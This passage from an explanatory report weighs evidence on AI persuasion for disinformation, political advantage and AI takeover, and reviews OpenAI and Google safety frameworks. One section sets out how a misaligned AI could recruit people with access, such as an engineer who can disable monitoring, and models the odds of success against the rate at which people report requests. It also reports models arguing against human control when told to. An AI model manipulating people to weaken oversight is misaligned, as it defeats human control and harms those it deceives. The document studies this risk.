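About 15% of AI's effect on attitudes remained after 5 to 10 months, so a conversation in spring would do little for a candidate in November. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat the message, so fading would matter less there if repetition sustains the effect.

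### A misaligned AI that recruits people

Tadepalli summarises the takeover argument as the worry that an AI unable to act in the world by itself could convince humans to act for it. For that to happen:

1. A misaligned AI would have to try to persuade people to serve its goals.
2. It would have to succeed with people who could help it, such as an engineer who can switch off monitoring.
3. Nobody else could notice and stop it in time.
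4. What those people did would have to give it power that it couldn't get more easily in some other way.

Persuasion experiments mainly bear on whether it would succeed, and they test something quite different.

| | Typical experiment | Takeover scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One conversation of about 10 minutes | Possibly months of daily use |
| Person | A paid stranger | Someone chosen for their access or vulnerability |
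| Methods | Mostly arguments and facts | Lies, fake evidence, flattery or threats |
| Outcome | Points on an attitude scale | A risky action |
| Success | A higher average | One person may be enough |

The last row makes averages misleading. If each person the AI approaches has a probability p of agreeing to help, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of N people agrees is:

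1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 200, that is 87%. A survey experiment on the same people would find almost no average effect.

But people who refuse may also report the request. If a fraction r of them do, and one report is enough to end the attempt, the probability that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

An AI might make a request to one person after another until someone complies or reports it. If each person has a 1% chance of complying and half of those who refuse report the request, the AI succeeds 2% of the time. If only 1% of refusers report it, the AI succeeds 50% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on how often people report suspicious requests, which the persuasion experiments don't measure.

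An early essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes three persuaders that might be dangerous. It estimates the chance that each would be technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning:

- **Highly competent persuader (15%):** People know that it may be lying and can talk to it for as long as they like. Even so, about half come away trusting it more than their other sources of information for the next few days.
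- **Companion (30%):** After some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with it. It influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- **Assistant (30%):** It is so reliable on questions people can check that about half of them trust it on questions they can't, and let it filter their news.

The essay calls these "very made-up numbers". Its case for the companion and the assistant is that persuasion today is limited by how much personal attention a human can give. It doubts the highly competent persuader mainly because evolution would have selected against people who were easily manipulated by strangers, which may leave few easy tricks to find. It also notes that MKUltra, an attempt to develop extreme manipulation, had little success.

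Very few studies test anything like the companion or the assistant. Costello and colleagues come closest on deception, because they allowed the models to lie. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and they reported greater trust in AI. So lying did not make the AI seem less trustworthy, at least in a short conversation. But in the quiz with Claude, people followed its advice less often after it argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. Over months, an AI that lied often might lose its influence, while one that lied only once, about something important, might not.

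Neither positive nor null results settle the takeover argument, because both come from short, harmless encounters. Shifting a stranger's view of the state pension is very different from getting an engineer to break the rules.

### Ability and willingness

A model that can persuade people won't necessarily try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether a model attempts to persuade a user of a statement when told to. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to join a terrorist group.

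GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade close to 0% of the time on topics that almost everyone would consider harmful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described the task as research and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without that wording, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. Its compliance rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers set it to reason more before answering.

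These differences have little to do with ability. They show that developers can make a capable model refuse, and that a newer model can be worse at refusing than the one it replaces. They also matter for misuse, because most people who want to spread propaganda with AI will use whatever model is available.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less strict about conspiracy theories and about undermining human control of AI. They refused only 15% to 20% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. These low refusal rates are limited evidence for the takeover argument because the test measures obedience. A model that argues against human control when told to may have no goal of its own, and a misaligned model could refuse every such request but still manipulate people when it suited its goals.

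### Reasons to adjust the evidence up or down

The published experiments may underestimate how persuasive AI is. The last conversations against human experts took place in May 2026, before OpenAI's Astra model. Ethics rules also stop researchers from using some methods a criminal would use. Kowal and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically test whether AI can talk people into terrorism.

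Prompts may not bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document it uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to track, treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Training could also make a model more persuasive. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, which would then learn from their reported opinions. The four experiments against expert humans included fewer than 19,000 conversations. The essay acknowledges that such training would be flawed because an opinion reported straight after a chat may not last or affect what the person does.

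The experiments may also overestimate AI's influence, because their participants agreed to take part, had little to lose by changing their minds, and mostly drifted back towards their old views.

How much each limitation matters depends on the safety argument. Using willing participants greatly inflates estimates of what a campaign could achieve by texting strangers, but it matters less for an AI that someone already uses at work. The fading of persuasive effects weakens a long election campaign but hardly matters for an AI trying to get someone to act the same day. The low stakes matter most for the takeover argument, because survey participants lose nothing by changing their minds about the monarchy, while an engineer who switches off monitoring could lose their job.

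The upward adjustments apply to estimates of how persuasive a model could be, while most of the downward ones apply to estimates of what that persuasiveness achieves. A test can therefore underestimate a model's ability to persuade and still overestimate its effect on an election.

### Forethought's estimate

In October 2026, Linch tried to combine all this into a single estimate for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The estimate uses four levels of persuasive ability:

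1. The median person
2. The median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale
3. The best humans, such as top diplomats or comedians
4. Superhuman, meaning clearly better than the best humans in several important ways

Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasiveness is between that of the median person and the median professional. The experiments suggest it is at the top of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the real world. Linch describes the uncertainty as moderate.

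The estimate is lower than the lab results partly because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include getting attention, building relationships, deceiving people and starting ideological movements as well as winning arguments. On that definition, a chatbot that nobody replies to would count as unpersuasive, however good its arguments. Someone who defines persuasion as changing the minds of people who are already listening could accept the same evidence and reach a higher estimate.

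Linch also argues that lab tests may understate how persuasive AI is. In OpenAI's own test, raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the secret Reddit experiment put its AI-written comments at the 98th percentile of real users. Linch considers the Reddit experiment more realistic because the AI lied, as a malicious AI would. That is a fair point about methods, but the two percentiles measure different things and neither is reliable, so they are a weak basis for comparing AI's persuasiveness in the lab and in the field.

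Linch's follow-up essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), places mid-2026 AI between professionals and the best humans in lab settings, but between the median person and professionals in the real world. According to the essay, industries that depend on persuasion seem to be adopting AI no faster than other white-collar industries. If AI were already as good as professionals at much of the job, Linch would expect adoption closer to the rapid pace in software engineering. Slow adoption is only indirect evidence, because a campaign might avoid a persuasive chatbot for fear of annoying voters or being caught in a lie.

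The takeover argument is about future systems, so estimates of how persuasive AI is today can't settle it. Linch thinks AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, and that this would matter in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. But Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. If it arrives after that, persuasion may be only one of several dangerous abilities, and perhaps not the most important.

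### How developers and regulators treat persuasion

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Tadepalli that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the second version, quotes the original's highest threshold, "Critical", which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Experiments have found nothing close to that. AI won over 48% of the people who initially opposed its position on a policy, but they didn't have to act on their new view.

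OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, that it would keep studying persuasion and investigating misuse, and that many of the risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be:

- plausible
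- measurable
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, meaning impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails to meet. Cheap mass disinformation might count as net new, because that criterion mentions cost, but it would rarely cause enough measurable harm to count as severe. A takeover would easily count as severe and might be impossible to remedy, but the risk is hard to measure because existing experiments don't test the kind of persuasion it would involve.

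The framework still covers part of the takeover argument under other names. It lists two areas for further research: "Long-range Autonomy", which can include tricking people through social engineering, and "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception. The removal therefore matters most for disinformation and political influence.

Critics objected at the time. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, one such critique, accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argues that OpenAI should still track it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

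OpenAI is changing the framework again, but for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite follows concerns about Astra's hacking ability and a break-in by an unreleased model during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) still evaluates Astra under the framework published in April 2025.

European rules have led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, in a different document. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law, so it covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe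 harm, with examples starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

But it sets no levels for manipulation, although it sets three each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which leave a trail of accounts and requests. It is less convincing when a chatbot slants its replies because of how its developer trained it, since the same developer would be doing the monitoring.

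Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it added to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that Google has since tightened security for three types of dangerous capability. They appear to be manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

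In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but Google reported no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues disagree with that emphasis, because the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. If 20% of people had changed their belief before, doubling the odds would raise that to 33%. The increase was not statistically significant because the margins of error were wide, so the result is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective and no evidence that it wasn't. Google has since moved on to newer models, and published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October.

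Most persuasion experiments would not show whether a model had crossed a threshold like Google's, because the rules focus on manipulation and most of the experiments measure how well AI argues. Simon distinguishes manipulation, which deceives people, from persuasion, which gives them reasons they can inspect and reject.

### Weights

The weights below refer to how much each finding supports or undermines the argument, not to how likely the argument is to be true.

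| Argument | Finding relied on | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass disinformation | A single AI message is about as persuasive as a human one | High | Several teams found this, and cheap text only needs to match human text |
| Mass disinformation | AI lets propagandists publish more | Moderate | A real propaganda site did so, but there is no evidence that it gained readers |
| Mass disinformation | Readers believe false claims more when AI wrote them | Low | The results conflict, and the argument works without this |
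| Advantage for the controller | AI is more persuasive than experts in a text conversation | Moderate | The lab evidence is strong, but campaigns struggle to start conversations and rivals can use AI too |
| Advantage for the controller | Personal data makes AI much more persuasive | Low | The largest test found a gain of less than half a point |
| Misaligned AI | AI is more persuasive than experts in a text conversation | Low | Short chats with strangers don't test whether AI can get a chosen person to take a serious risk |
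| Misaligned AI | AI can mislead people about as well as it can inform them | Moderate | The experiments tested deception directly, but only in brief conversations |
| Misaligned AI | Models argue against human control when told to | Low | Following an instruction doesn't show that a model has such a goal |
| Misaligned AI, as a counterargument | AI often only matches people, and its effects fade | Low | The AI may need only one person to act once |
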